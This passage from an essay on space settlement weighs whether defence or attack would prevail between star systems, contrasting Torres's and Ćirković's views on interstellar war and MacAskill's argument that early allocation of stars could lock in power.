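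Millidge acknowledges that attack and defence are more evenly balanced over shorter distances, such as between neighbouring stars. The Moon is about 60 trillion times closer to Earth than Andromeda is. If defenders have the advantage because attackers must travel a long way and rely on old information, a settlement on the Moon would have little of that advantage against Earth.

### War between the stars

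The nearest stars are a few light years away. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that people who spread among them would evolve into many species with different cultures and beliefs. Torres compared the result to what the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called "warre", a condition in which there is no common authority and everybody has reason to fear everybody else. Civilizations would live in constant anxiety even when they weren't fighting.

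The astronomer Milan Ćirković disagreed in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argued that defenders of a planetary system would know far more about it than an invader, have much shorter supply lines and gather their forces faster. They could also destroy whatever the invader had come to steal. An aggressor would do better to take one of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. People who wanted to spread a religion or ideology could do it more cheaply by radio.

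Ćirković also rejected Torres's suggestion that someone might build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release. Even with that much energy, it would take tens of millions of years.

These arguments work well against the idea of wars for plunder or conquest, but less well against the idea of wars started out of fear. A civilization that expects its neighbour to attack one day may only want to destroy that neighbour first, and a projectile sent to do that doesn't have to brake. Ćirković expects species that have moved beyond biological evolution to stop being aggressive. That is a guess, since nobody has observed such a species, and even a calm planner might still strike first out of caution. But fear alone isn't enough to support Torres's claim that war would be constant. If most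 people lived in scattered habitats, a first strike would leave many survivors with a reason to retaliate.

Neither view is much help in assessing a dispute over Mars. Ćirković calls communication delays of minutes or hours "rather trivial" and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires. He thinks only much longer delays would have some of the consequences that Torres fears. His claim that defenders have the advantage also excludes cases where one side has far better technology. He considers such a gap very unlikely between two human groups around different stars, but it is quite possible between Earth and a young settlement.

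### What lasting defence would lock in

If defenders have the advantage between the stars, the first people to reach a star system might keep it indefinitely. In the essay on path dependence mentioned earlier, William MacAskill of Forethought argues that the initial division of star systems would then have an enormous influence on the future. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep their power. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed system of allocation could lock in its designers' mistakes.

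MacAskill thinks the race could start soon after AI begins to speed up technology. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Robots on board would build industry on arrival. A power that controlled most of the Solar System's energy could therefore claim the stars before independent settlers had the means to leave.

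Past defensive advantages have been temporary. Castles protected their owners until attackers had good cannon, and tanks helped to end the stalemate of trench warfare. MacAskill suggests the advantage might last this time if civilizations ran out of important things to invent. Nobody knows whether that will happen, or whether defence would still be ahead if it did.

Strong defences would protect bad governments as well as good ones. Refugees who reached a distant star could live without fear of the power they had fled, but a dictator who got there first would be just as safe, and nobody outside could free the people born under the dictator's rule.
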